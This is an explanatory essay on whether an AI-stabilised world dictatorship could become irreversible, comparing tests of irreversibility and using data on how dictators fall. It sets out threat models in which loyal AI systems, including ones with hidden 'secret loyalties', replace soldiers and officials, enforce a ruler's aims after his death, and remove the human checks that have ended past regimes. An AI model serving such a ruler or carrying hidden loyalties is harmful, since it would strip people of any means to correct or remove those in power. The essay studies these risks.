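# AI-Stabilised Personal Dictatorship: Would It Be Irreversible?

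## What the scenario is and why it is feared

An AI-stabilised personal dictatorship is a hypothetical regime in which one person holds all political power and artificial intelligence (AI) keeps that person in place. In the most feared version, the regime covers the whole world, or is at least too strong for anyone to challenge, and the ruler lives for centuries or longer. No such regime exists, and some of the technology it would need may never arrive. Writers on the long-term future still return to it often because it looks like a political disaster with no way out, whereas every tyranny so far has ended or still could.

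### One person in charge

The scenario is an extreme form of a familiar kind of government, personalist dictatorship, in which one person, rather than a party, an army or a family council, decides policy and appointments. Under party rule, the leader answers to senior colleagues who can sometimes remove him, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the party outlives him. Under military rule, the officers govern as a group, and if a general displeases the others, they may send him back to barracks or to prison. A personalist ruler has escaped the control of such bodies or keeps them only for show. Real regimes mix these types. Stalin, for example, ruled through a party that he had terrorised into obedience.

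A personal dictatorship relies so heavily on one man that his death is a crisis of state. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2015), North Korean officials waited 34 hours to announce the death of Kim Il-sung in 1994, and more than two days to announce that of his son Kim Jong-il in 2011. According to the same commentary, they could hardly have kept either death secret for weeks, because the ruling bureaucracy wants to know its own position. A one-man regime therefore depends both on a ruler who will eventually die and on a large staff of officials with interests of their own.

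The scenario does away with both dependencies. It has four parts:

- There is a single ruler, who shares power with nobody.
- His reach is worldwide, or so great that nobody can challenge it from outside.
- AI systems do the policing, fighting, administration and monitoring that human officials and soldiers do now.
- His life is greatly extended, whether by a cure for ageing or by some more exotic means.

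In a weaker version of the scenario, the dictatorship controls only one country. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers and global problems, includes the case of a large country whose rulers entrench themselves indefinitely while the rest of the world remains free. That would be dreadful for the people inside, but the free world might one day grow strong enough to intervene, which is why the strongest form of the scenario is global.

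### What the AI would have to be like

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all such work. A dictator could use AGI to staff his ministries and secret police with software. If he alone had superintelligence, he might also out-invent and out-plan every other government.

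Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". The blogger thezvi quotes his definition in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and finds it a fine alternative to AGI. Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work on its own for indefinite periods with all the digital tools a person has, and can run as many copies in parallel. He sums this up as a country of geniuses in a data centre. The copying matters a good deal for the scenario because a ruler who has one competent and obedient digital official can have a million as soon as he has the hardware.

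An AI can be highly capable without being loyal to a would-be dictator. A loyal AI would reliably carry out his wishes, whatever the law, the public or its designers might prefer. He must either build this loyalty in or take over systems that will follow whoever commands them. Some researchers worry that he might build it in secretly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It recommends that AI projects audit their systems for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group.

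Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world becomes almost certain to persist. The feature could be who rules or the values by which he rules. One can persist without the other, since a man might stay in power for a thousand years and govern quite differently by the end. Stable totalitarianism is a form of lock-in in which totalitarian rule lasts for many centuries or forever.

### How the idea developed

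The idea that a tyrant's lifespan limits tyranny is old. Charlie Chaplin's closing speech in *The Great Dictator* (1940) includes the line "so long as men die liberty will never perish". *Forever Leaders*, a short forum post, starts from that speech and asks what would happen if medical advances made the premise false. One reply complained, fairly, that people had been discussing this since before the commenter was born. Much of the more detailed argument about why totalitarian regimes end, and what might stop them from ending, comes from an economist.

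*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a volume on global catastrophic risks, opens with the more than 100 million civilians who died under the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. Caplan remarks that those governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to remake people into willing servants. A personalist dictatorship need not have that aim. "Personalist" describes who decides, while "totalitarian" describes how much of life the regime tries to control, so a personal dictator with perfect AI enforcement could in principle leave his subjects' private lives alone.

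In draft excerpts posted on Econlib as *What the Future* (2005), Caplan starts by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing at home fell sharply after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese life return to something more normal. Hitler's Reich, which was meant to last a thousand years, was defeated in war after less than thirteen. Caplan then asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If something in totalitarianism makes it short-lived, the world can expect to outlast any future outbreak, but if these regimes were merely unlucky, later ones might learn from their mistakes.

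Caplan's answer is about succession. To last, a totalitarian state has to keep finding leaders as committed as its founders. It also has to keep up with richer and more inventive neighbours, so its rising officials need to know what goes on abroad, and what they learn demoralises them. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma: the regime either falls behind or ends up with leaders who no longer believe in the system.

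Caplan explained the mechanism in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*. He said that totalitarian regimes are uncreative, so living standards elsewhere pull ahead and people notice. A growing free world also gains a military edge. But he said the biggest problem in practice is morale in the inner circle. In his view, the Soviet Union could have continued if the people at the top had not lost faith in it.

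Two dangers follow from this. The first is any technology that solves the succession problem, most directly by removing the need for a successor. Caplan also considered cruder methods. In a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagines a regime that bars people with a genetic leaning towards critical thinking from the party, or breeds loyal citizens, until closet sceptics have almost no chance of reaching the top. The second danger is political movement towards a world government. A regime that covers the Earth has no foreign army to fear and no prosperous neighbour for its officials to envy, so it no longer faces either side of the dilemma.

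In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord classifies the dystopias from which humanity could not recover by whether the people living in them want them. He calls the most familiar type the "enforced dystopia", a world that its inhabitants hate and cannot escape. He counts this as an existential catastrophe even though nobody need go extinct. Ord cites Hitler and Stalin as a proof of principle, since each built an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control at home, but he doubts that either had the means to make it last. He thinks AI could change that by monitoring in detail everything that happens in public, online and off. He also notes that encrypted messaging and the internet help rebels, so the balance between control and freedom might stay the same or even shift towards freedom. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' profile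 quotes him at length.

The current version of the 80,000 Hours profile turns these concerns into a sequence. For stable totalitarianism to ruin the whole future, a totalitarian regime has to emerge; it has to dominate the world or a substantial part of it; and it has to entrench itself indefinitely. The last step, entrenchment, is where past regimes failed, and 80,000 Hours attributes the failures to three checks, alone or in combination. AI might weaken each of them:

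| Check on past regimes | How it worked | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge | A large lead in AI brings a military lead, which allows conquest or mere threats |
| Resistance | Competing factions or popular movements undermined the leaders | Surveillance and lie detection expose opponents early, and autonomous weapons do not mutiny |
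| Succession | Regimes liberalised or collapsed after a harsh leader died or stepped down | AI speeds up research into longer life, or goes on enforcing the ruler's aims after his death |

80,000 Hours regards the whole sequence as unlikely, partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back.

The concern has since spread beyond philosophers and career advisers. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei asks readers to imagine powerful AI as a new country that appears in about 2027, with 50 million people who are all more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and can think ten times as fast as everyone else. One of his five worries is that a dictator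 or a rogue company might control this country and use it to dominate the world. Thezvi criticises much else in the essay but agrees on this point, arguing that if such AI could take over the world, so could whoever controls it.

The tools Amodei names, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each individual over years, and a strategic adviser he nicknames a "virtual Bismarck". Together these cover much of what an army, a secret police, a propaganda ministry and a cabinet now do for a dictator. This scenario differs from Caplan's, in which totalitarians had to keep a ruling party faithful from one generation to the next, because a ruler with these tools might not need a party.

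### The argument in four premises

Together, these ideas form a short argument that the dictatorship would never end. Few writers state it in exactly this form, but it explains why the case has become a standard example of an irreversible dystopia.

1. **The ruler needs no helpers.** AI systems do the work of his soldiers, police, officials and labourers, so nobody can bring him down by refusing to obey, and a popular uprising finds no troops to win over.
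2. **The ruler has no rivals.** No foreign state or domestic group is strong enough to defeat him, and his surveillance catches any that begins to grow.
3. **The ruler does not die.** Medicine holds off ageing and disease, his defences hold off assassins and accidents, and the question of succession never comes up.
4. **The ruler does not change his mind.** He goes on wanting to rule alone, and never chooses to share power or give it up.

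Therefore nothing ends the regime.

The argument tries to rule out every way the dictatorship could end. The first three premises are meant to rule out endings forced on the ruler: coups and revolts, defeat from outside, and death. The fourth rules out endings he chooses, such as abdication or a constitution that binds him. If the premises cover every possible ending and all hold for good, the conclusion follows.

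Part of the argument's appeal is its simplicity. A ruling party has to recruit members, any of whom may turn out to be a reformer like Gorbachev, and a world government has offices that change hands. This scenario involves only one person and a set of machines that obey him. The first three premises also correspond fairly closely to the causes that 80,000 Hours finds in the historical record, so it is easy to picture a ruler dealing with them one after another. People already disagree about how much the third would add by itself. Caplan puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, disagrees.

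None of the three checks corresponds to the fourth premise, although a change of mind at the top is close to the centre of Caplan's own account. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* includes a summary by a reader who takes Caplan to hold that Soviet communism fell because Stalin's successors lost their nerve. If one man rules forever, no successor can bring such a loss of nerve, so it could come only from the ruler himself.

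A ruler who changed his mind could also act on it unusually easily. A loyal AI that crushes every revolt on his orders would presumably hold free elections on his orders too, and no party or army would stand in the way. In the other solution to succession that 80,000 Hours describes, an AI keeps pursuing a dead dictator's goals. Engineers could try to hold that AI's goals constant with error-correcting software and many copies, but the profile offers no comparable technique for holding a living ruler's goals constant.

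The fourth premise is a claim about psychology, and it is the least studied of the premises. Historians can examine how hundreds of dictators fell, armies are testing autonomous weapons, and biologists study ageing in animals and people, but nobody has observed a person holding unchallenged power for two hundred years. The premise presupposes answers, usually unstated, to several questions about such a person: whether he would mellow, whether he would still want the same things once he had nothing to fear, how much he would remember of who he was when he took power, and what he might do to his own brain.

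## Choosing a test of irreversibility

The four-premise argument concludes that nothing ends the regime. Someone who accepts this might mean that the ruler's victims are powerless, or that nobody at all could stop him, or only that an ending is very unlikely. Others who call the scenario irreversible are thinking of damage that would outlast it. A dictatorship can be irreversible in one of these senses and not in another, so the verdict depends on the test. There are four to choose from, and a regime that meets one of them counts as irreversible in that sense:

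- The subjects' test: the people living under the regime cannot end it.
- The no-exit test: nobody can end it, the ruler included.
- The probability test: the chance that it ends within a stated period is below a stated threshold.
- The value test: much of what the future could have been worth is gone, even if the regime ends.

### Powerless subjects

The subjects' test is closest to how people usually talk about tyranny. If citizens cannot vote, strike or fight their way out, the regime is in effect irreversible for them, since they can only hope that the ruler relents. The test is also fairly easy to apply, because one only has to check whether soldiers, workers or voters have any power over the ruler. If the first two premises of the argument are true, they have none.

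This test sets a low bar because it ignores how long the dictator will rule. A dictator who will resign next week meets it as easily as one who will rule for billions of years. Similarly, a prisoner cannot end a five-year sentence, but we would not call the sentence irreversible.

This test also gives an odd answer when the subjects have no wish to be free. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the population of a dictatorship with advanced AI would probably endorse its leader, because most new beings would be AIs designed to do so, and it might become possible to choose human children's preferences too. A ruler who is certain that nobody will rebel has no need to watch or disarm anyone. His subjects might then have the means to overthrow him, so the regime would count as reversible under this test, even though it would be more secure than one that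 rests on fear.

### A ruler who could stop

The no-exit test takes "irreversible" literally. Ord (2020) comes close to it in *The Precipice*, where he sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. But he does not require strict impossibility. MacAskill (2025), in the *Better Futures* series, quotes him as describing key features of such a civilisation as "almost impossible to change". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes another passage, in which he includes cases where some remote chance of recovery remains.

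A living ruler's regime does not meet even this softened standard, because a loyal AI would obey his order to dissolve it. The dictatorship is therefore irreversible under the subjects' test, but it is reversible under the no-exit test unless he constrains his later choices, for example by giving the AI orders he cannot revoke or by preventing his own values from changing.

MacAskill concludes that impossibility is the wrong standard, not that the scenario was never irreversible. A definition limited to states that nobody can leave would exclude cases in which powerful people could change their views and remake society but never do, and he regards these as some of the central cases of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) rejects Ord's wording for a different reason. It argues that before calling something almost impossible to change, one has to settle whose abilities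 count and which options those agents really have. That is often difficult, for instance when someone has created an agent to dislike certain changes.

Extinction would be irreversible for humanity, because nobody would be left to reverse it, but civilisation might still return to this part of the cosmos. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called extinction the most striking and graspable form of existential risk. If humans die out and most other mammals do not, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would rebuild civilisation while the Earth is still habitable. If nothing on Earth ever did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If these replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

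Rule by an AI with fixed goals is a harder case. Suppose the dictator has died and left an AI to enforce his constitution forever. No human can end the regime. The AI controls every weapon and every office, so it has the physical means to stand down, but its goals rule that out. If having the means is enough to make a regime reversible, AI rule is as reversible as a living man's rule. If the ruler must also be able to want the change, AI rule meets the no-exit test, but so might the rule of a man who cannot want to step down. On either reading, the difference between the AI and the man is how likely each is to change, because the methods that might keep an AI's goals fixed would not work on an ordinary human ruler.

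### How small a chance

The probability test doesn't require anyone to decide what the ruler "can" do. *AGI and Lock-in* takes roughly this approach. It counts a feature of the world as locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The paper also describes institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions. An AI-stabilised dictatorship would be one of these, and would last exactly as long as its ruler chose to keep it.

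Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "probability" to mean the forecast of an observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still cannot predict things like the weather. Suppose this observer had watched a million undying dictators. The regime would be very stable if 990,000 of them never gave up power, but not if most did so within 300 years. Someone today who has no idea which pattern holds might give each a 50% chance, but that is different from knowing that half of all dictators give up power. Better psychology could settle which pattern holds. But if half of all dictators give up power, psychologists may never be able to predict better than chance whether a new one will.

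The test is useless without a period. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, points out that even a very low yearly risk, if it stays steady, can practically guarantee a catastrophe in the end. The same arithmetic applies to welcome events, such as a ruler freeing his subjects. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the regime ends, given that it has lasted so far. If *h* stays constant, the chance that the regime ends within *T* years is

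1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With an annual hazard rate *h* of one in a thousand, the chance that the regime ends is about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. To keep that chance below 10%, *h* has to stay below about one in 9,500 for a thousand years, or about one in 9.5 million for a million years. MacAskill mentions a stricter way to model lock-in, as an "absorbing state", which a system never leaves once it has entered. A regime with any constant chance of ending, however small, is not in an absorbing state.

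A regime might never end if its hazard rate keeps falling fast enough. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then for another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing power is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty and 2.5% in the next forty, and goes on halving as the periods double. The regime then has about an 81% chance of never ending. Planning and spending might well reduce the risk of revolt in this way, but it is much less clear that the chance of the ruler changing his mind would also fall.

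One objection to the probability test is that nobody knows the probabilities, and any threshold is partly arbitrary. Another is that the test measures whether a regime would persist, not whether it is bad, so a contented democracy could meet it too. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes a related problem with its own definition, which does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind. Even so, the probability test seems the best of the four for judging whether the dictatorship would last. Anyone who uses it has to count every way the dictatorship could end, including by the ruler's own choice, and specify the period they mean.

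### What the future loses

Whether the dictatorship would last is only part of what people fear, and the value test is meant to capture the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He distinguishes four classes:

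- Human extinction: humanity ends prematurely.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has all the major technologies that are possible.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

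A world dictator could cause stagnation by banning research, a flawed realisation by building a mature civilisation around himself, or ruination by seizing a mature civilisation that was already flourishing. In each case, the loss of potential must be permanent. The regime could end and still qualify if it left humanity with little to recover.

One could judge that loss by the actual outcome or by expectations at the time. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses an AI-facilitated totalitarian takeover to show the difference. Suppose the takeover seems highly likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, an observer shortly afterwards cannot be sure that one has happened, because the dictatorship might still be short-lived. Strangely, this definition would also count helping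 a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if it led, through some untraceable chain of causes, to a permanent tyranny a century later.

Greaves leans towards judging by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, though she does not claim to have a conclusive argument for it. On that approach, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens if it lowers expected value far enough, even if the dictatorship happens to end centuries later.

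MacAskill prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence, which is broader than lock-in. An event's effects are persistently path-dependent if they could easily not have occurred, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future. He regards lock-in as a high degree of persistent path-dependence, with no sharp threshold. He gives the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant power after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country won could still greatly affect the far future.

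MacAskill treats a world dictatorship in the same way. The dictator might later cede power or reflect extensively on his values, so more than one future could remain open. But MacAskill thinks the takeover would clearly have persistent effects, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and would never have to hear an opposing argument. A dictatorship could therefore shape the far future even if it ended before then.

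He also expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century as outcomes become settled, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average, and a fall of a third would narrow the standard deviation by about 18%. The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement and covers everything from AI-enforced institutions to space settlement, so it is not the probability that a dictatorship will arise or last. If he is right, most of the uncertainty about how well the future goes will remain in 2100.

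The main difficulty with the value test is that people disagree about value. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, partly because philosophers dispute how to count people who would never exist. A test that weighs the whole future faces the same dispute. The test also needs a cut-off for "much". MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. Half would be a natural cut-off here too, though it is no less arbitrary than a threshold for probability.

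### Release after 800 years

Suppose a dictator takes over the world, rules alone for 800 years, and then orders his AI to hold free elections and obey the winners. Suppose also that in every one of those years there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that he would do it. The four tests give different answers:

| Test | Was the regime irreversible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects' test | Yes, until the day of release | About thirty generations had no means of ending it |
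| No-exit test | No, not even on the first day | The ruler could have given the order at any time |
| Probability test, 10% threshold | Yes over a century, no over a thousand years | The chance of release was 9.5% in the first century and 63% over a thousand years |
| Value test | It depends on what he destroyed | Elections restore freedom but cannot undo every loss |

The release does not settle the probability test. If the yearly chance had been one in a million, the chance of release within 800 years would have been only about 0.08%. The regime would have met almost any threshold, and its subjects would have been very lucky. A regime can therefore count as irreversible even though it ended, odd as that sounds, just as a patient can recover from a disease that kills 999 people in a thousand.

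Under the value test, an 800-year dictatorship would not count as irreversible if the ruler handed the world back much as he had found it and civilisation then lasted another million years. His reign would have been terrible to live through, but it would have taken up less than 0.1% of that time. However, 800 years is long enough for a ruler to do harm that no election can repair. An election cannot bring back the people he killed or give freedom to those who lived and died under him.

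He could also have erased whole cultures. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving genocide out of his philosophy. It argues that people who commit genocide seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, and that this fits Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk. Even if some genocides don't destroy humanity's potential as drastically as that definition requires, the loss can still be permanent. Once the last speakers of a language are dead and the regime has destroyed the recordings, no later government can revive the language. A ruler with 800 years and complete surveillance could do this to nearly every culture but his own.

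Lost resources are less moving, but they might matter more on a cosmic scale. Any fuel the dictator had burned would be gone. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. If the dictator had sent out AI colonies with permanent orders before he relented, a free Earth might have no way to recall them. If he had designed his subjects to adore him, they might well vote him back into power.

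Weighing losses as fractions of the whole future is troubling because, if that future could hold trillions of lives, the murder of a billion people counts as negligible. Few people would accept that as a full account of what the regime did, which is a good reason to state such losses separately, whatever the value test implies about the total.

### Long reigns and firm intentions

A dictatorship can last a very long time without being permanent, though the two are often confused. One that lasted eight hundred years, about the time since Magna Carta, would seem permanent to anyone living under it. But MacAskill expects the Earth to stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and almost all of that time could still be left to free people. *AGI and Lock-in* does count some lock-ins that eventually end, provided they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable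 the long-run future is. One example is a lock-in that ends when humanity's descendants meet aliens after a billion years. Evidence that a dictator could stay in power for centuries is far from enough to show a lock-in of this kind.

Another error is to judge by the ruler's present intentions. Julius Caesar took the title of dictator for life in early 44 BC, and senators killed him within weeks. A generation earlier, Sulla became dictator with no fixed term and resigned within a few years. An undying ruler would have to keep choosing to rule for as long as the regime lasted, and what he wants in his first year is weak evidence about what he will want in his seven-hundredth. A promise to leave is no more reliable, because power helps a ruler protect or promote whatever he values, as the Forethought essay argues. A man who sincerely means to step down in ten years may find, when the time comes,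 that he has the same reasons to stay a little longer.

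## Checking how dictators lose power and what a longer life would change

Political scientists have counted how often dictators since the Second World War lost power to their own helpers, lost power to rivals or died in office. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much would change if medicine abolished only old age, and how much more if AI also removed the other dangers.

### Overthrow by insiders

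Regime insiders have overthrown more dictators than popular uprisings or foreign armies have. Svolik (2012) divides a dictator's problems into controlling the masses and sharing power with the elites he rules through. Of all the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, Svolik found that roughly two-thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, such as coups and uprisings. Regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those, or something like 45% of all the dictators.

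The danger from insiders declines with time, because a ruler who survives his first years has usually got rid of the colleagues who could remove him. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) illustrates this with Soviet leaders. Colleagues ousted Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine, while the two who served longest, Stalin (26 years) and Leonid Brezhnev (18 years), died in office of natural causes.

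The same study covers the 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes that were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Among personalist rulers who had lasted at least twenty years, 40% died in office, while protests ousted 20%, civil wars 13%, and coups fewer than 10%. Of those who were also 65 or older, half died in office, and this older group ruled for 36 years on average.

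Insiders still play a part in these late endings. A mass protest usually succeeds only if the security forces refuse to protect the ruler or step in to remove him. Where long-serving rulers died in office, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the elite had agreed on the use of repression. In Uzbekistan, the security services were willing to put down the Andijan protests of 2005 by force, and President Islam Karimov ruled until his death eleven years later. Where rulers fell, senior figures had usually defected first, as several loyalists of Blaise Compaoré did in Burkina Faso some years before protests forced him out in 2014. An AI security force, if it worked, would let a ruler put down protests without insiders' consent.

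### One-man regimes and the rest

Personalist regimes have not been especially durable. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) catalogues 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its leader, as Iran's clerical regime outlived Ayatollah Khomeini. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median for military and personalist regimes was eight. An eight-year median corresponds to a failure rate of about 8% a year if the risk is the same every year.

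Other kinds of autocracy are more likely than personalist dictatorships to survive the loss of a leader. Even monarchs, the safest leaders in this record, faced a yearly risk of overthrow of about 5%, but monarchies ended at only about 2% a year. Military dictators lost office at 16% to 20% a year, and their regimes ended at about 13%. The leaders' rates exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions. In personalist dictatorships the two rates are close together, because the regime usually ends when the leader falls.

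Concentrating power in one man can also make a regime last longer, though. Military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, but *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that personalisation makes the military ones more durable.

Personalist rulers also have strong reasons to stay in power. In the 2014 data, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Only 16% escaped all three when a new autocracy replaced their regime, and only 36% did after a transition to democracy. Geddes and colleagues think this helps explain why personalist rulers seldom negotiate their departure. They suggest that an outside power trying to end such a regime would probably have to offer the dictator a safe exile. More than 80% of personalist regimes ended with some form of coercion.

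The record therefore includes few personal rulers who gave up power freely, and many of those who refused had good reason to fear what would happen to them afterwards. This makes the record a poor guide to what a ruler would do if his AI could protect him in retirement as well as it had in office.

### When a dictator dies

Chaplin's line about dictators and death suggests that a tyrant's funeral is a chance for freedom. Usually it has not been. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, looked at the regimes that ageing autocrats leave behind, using all 79 cases from 1946 to 2012 in which such a leader died in office of natural causes. They give the main figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

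| Outcome | After a death in office | After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| New autocracy, where the regime collapsed | 70% | 54% |

Their explanation is that a coup or revolt, unlike a natural death, is already a sign of discontent. A dictator who dies in office leaves behind officials who had chosen to support him until then, and who will lose their privileges if they fight over the succession. When Karimov died in 2016, power passed to his prime minister without a struggle, although the constitution assigned it to the chairman of the Senate.

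The leader's death brought down 22% of highly personalised dictatorships, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another institution to manage the handover. Most of the highly personalised regimes still survived, and the collapse of a dictatorship seldom leads to democracy. In the later study, when a personalist ruler left for any reason after twenty years or more, democracy followed within a year in only 20% of cases, and in 8% of cases where he was also at least 65.

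After a dictator leaves, autocracy tends to continue in a milder form. Repression usually eases over the next five years, especially after long-serving personalist rulers, perhaps because they become harsher towards the end. Khrushchev's liberalisation after Stalin is the best-known case.

Abolishing old age would therefore prevent fewer liberations than Chaplin supposed. A dictator's subjects would lose the easing that often comes with a new ruler, and the chance, every few decades, of getting a better one. One commenter on *Forever Leaders* objects that monarchies survived for generations although every king died. The post's author concedes that death does not guarantee liberty, but replies that it does guarantee change, which keeps liberty possible.

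### Four more years

In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Anders Sandberg described his estimate that authoritarian leaders would stay in power about four years longer on average if they did not age and nothing else about politics changed. That is an increase of about a third, since their average time in power is around 12 years. For this reason, he does not share Caplan's confidence that an immortal Stalin would still be in the Kremlin.

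His method was a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical statistics, which he fitted to databases of political leaders. In its simplest form, such a model gives a ruler's hazard rate as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b* × age)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline risk of losing power that depends on how long a ruler has been in power, and *b* measures how much each year of age adds to it. Any one ruler's age and time in power rise together, so separating the two effects requires comparing rulers who took power at different ages. Keeping the age term from rising gives an estimate of how long rulers would last without ageing.

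Sandberg's account of how dictators lose power matches other researchers' findings. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of falling. The risk drops as he disposes of these enemies, stays fairly low for a time, and then slowly rises, partly because of age. Sandberg says relatively few dictators die at home in bed. Most fall to the "other scary people" around them, some of whom get tired of waiting for their turn.

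The figure of four years is best treated as rough, because it comes from a spoken summary of what he called a little statistical model he had been playing around with. Its general size is still believable. If insiders remove nearly half of all dictators, many of them within a few years, a cure for old age would come too late to help most of them.

### The few who might never fall

The usual reply to Sandberg is that the longest reigns are more worrying than the average one. A single ruler who held on for a thousand years could do more lasting damage than a hundred who each gained a little time. A commenter on *Forever Leaders* argues that a cure for ageing would have done nothing for Bachir Gemayel, who was assassinated in 1982 within weeks of his election as president of Lebanon, but would probably have helped Stalin a great deal.

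Suppose that 2% of dictators had the skill and luck to stay in power for a thousand years if they did not age. They would be hard to detect in Sandberg's data, because 2% of the 181 rulers in the post-Cold War sample is fewer than four people, and all of them would have died or be growing old.

A more basic problem than the small number of cases is that old age has always cut off the observations before large differences in the risk of overthrow could show. Take two imaginary rulers who seize power at 45 and die of natural causes at 80, still in office. One has a 1% chance of being overthrown each year, and the other a 0.01% chance. The first had a 70% chance of lasting those 35 years and the second a 99.7% chance, so neither outcome would be surprising, and their entries in a database would look the same. Without ageing, the first could expect to rule for about a hundred years and the second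 for about ten thousand.

If that 2% exists, the average of four years is wrong too. Two rulers in every hundred gaining a thousand years each would alone add twenty years to the average. Sandberg's estimate is reliable only if no such group exists, and the statistics cannot show whether one does.

Entrenched rulers give the reply some further support. Half of the personalist rulers who had lasted twenty years and reached 65 died in office. If their yearly risks were constant, removing natural death would double their expected remaining time in office. These rulers, who had already proved hardest to remove, would therefore gain much more than dictators in general, for whom Sandberg found a gain of a third.

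None of this shows that any real dictator could have lasted a thousand years. All of them depended on soldiers and officials who might turn on them, and most had foreign enemies. A cure for ageing would also keep their opponents alive, and violent death, revolution and invasion would still limit their rule. Anyone who had to rely on other people probably could not have reduced the yearly risk of losing power to 0.01%, which is why the possibility of ruling without relying on them makes such a large difference.

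### Why the two changes multiply

To see how a longer life and AI stabilisation work together, suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power through politics (coups, revolts, wars and elections) and a 2% chance of dying naturally. These illustrative figures are close to the roughly 6% and 2% that Sandberg's averages would imply if the risks were constant.

When two small constant risks are added together, the expected length of rule is one divided by their sum. With a total of 10% a year, the dictator can expect to rule for 10 years. Now remove ageing, or cut the political risk to 0.1%, or do both:

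| | With ageing (2% a year) | Without ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Political risk of 8% a year | 10 years | 12.5 years |
| Political risk of 0.1% a year | About 48 years | 1,000 years |

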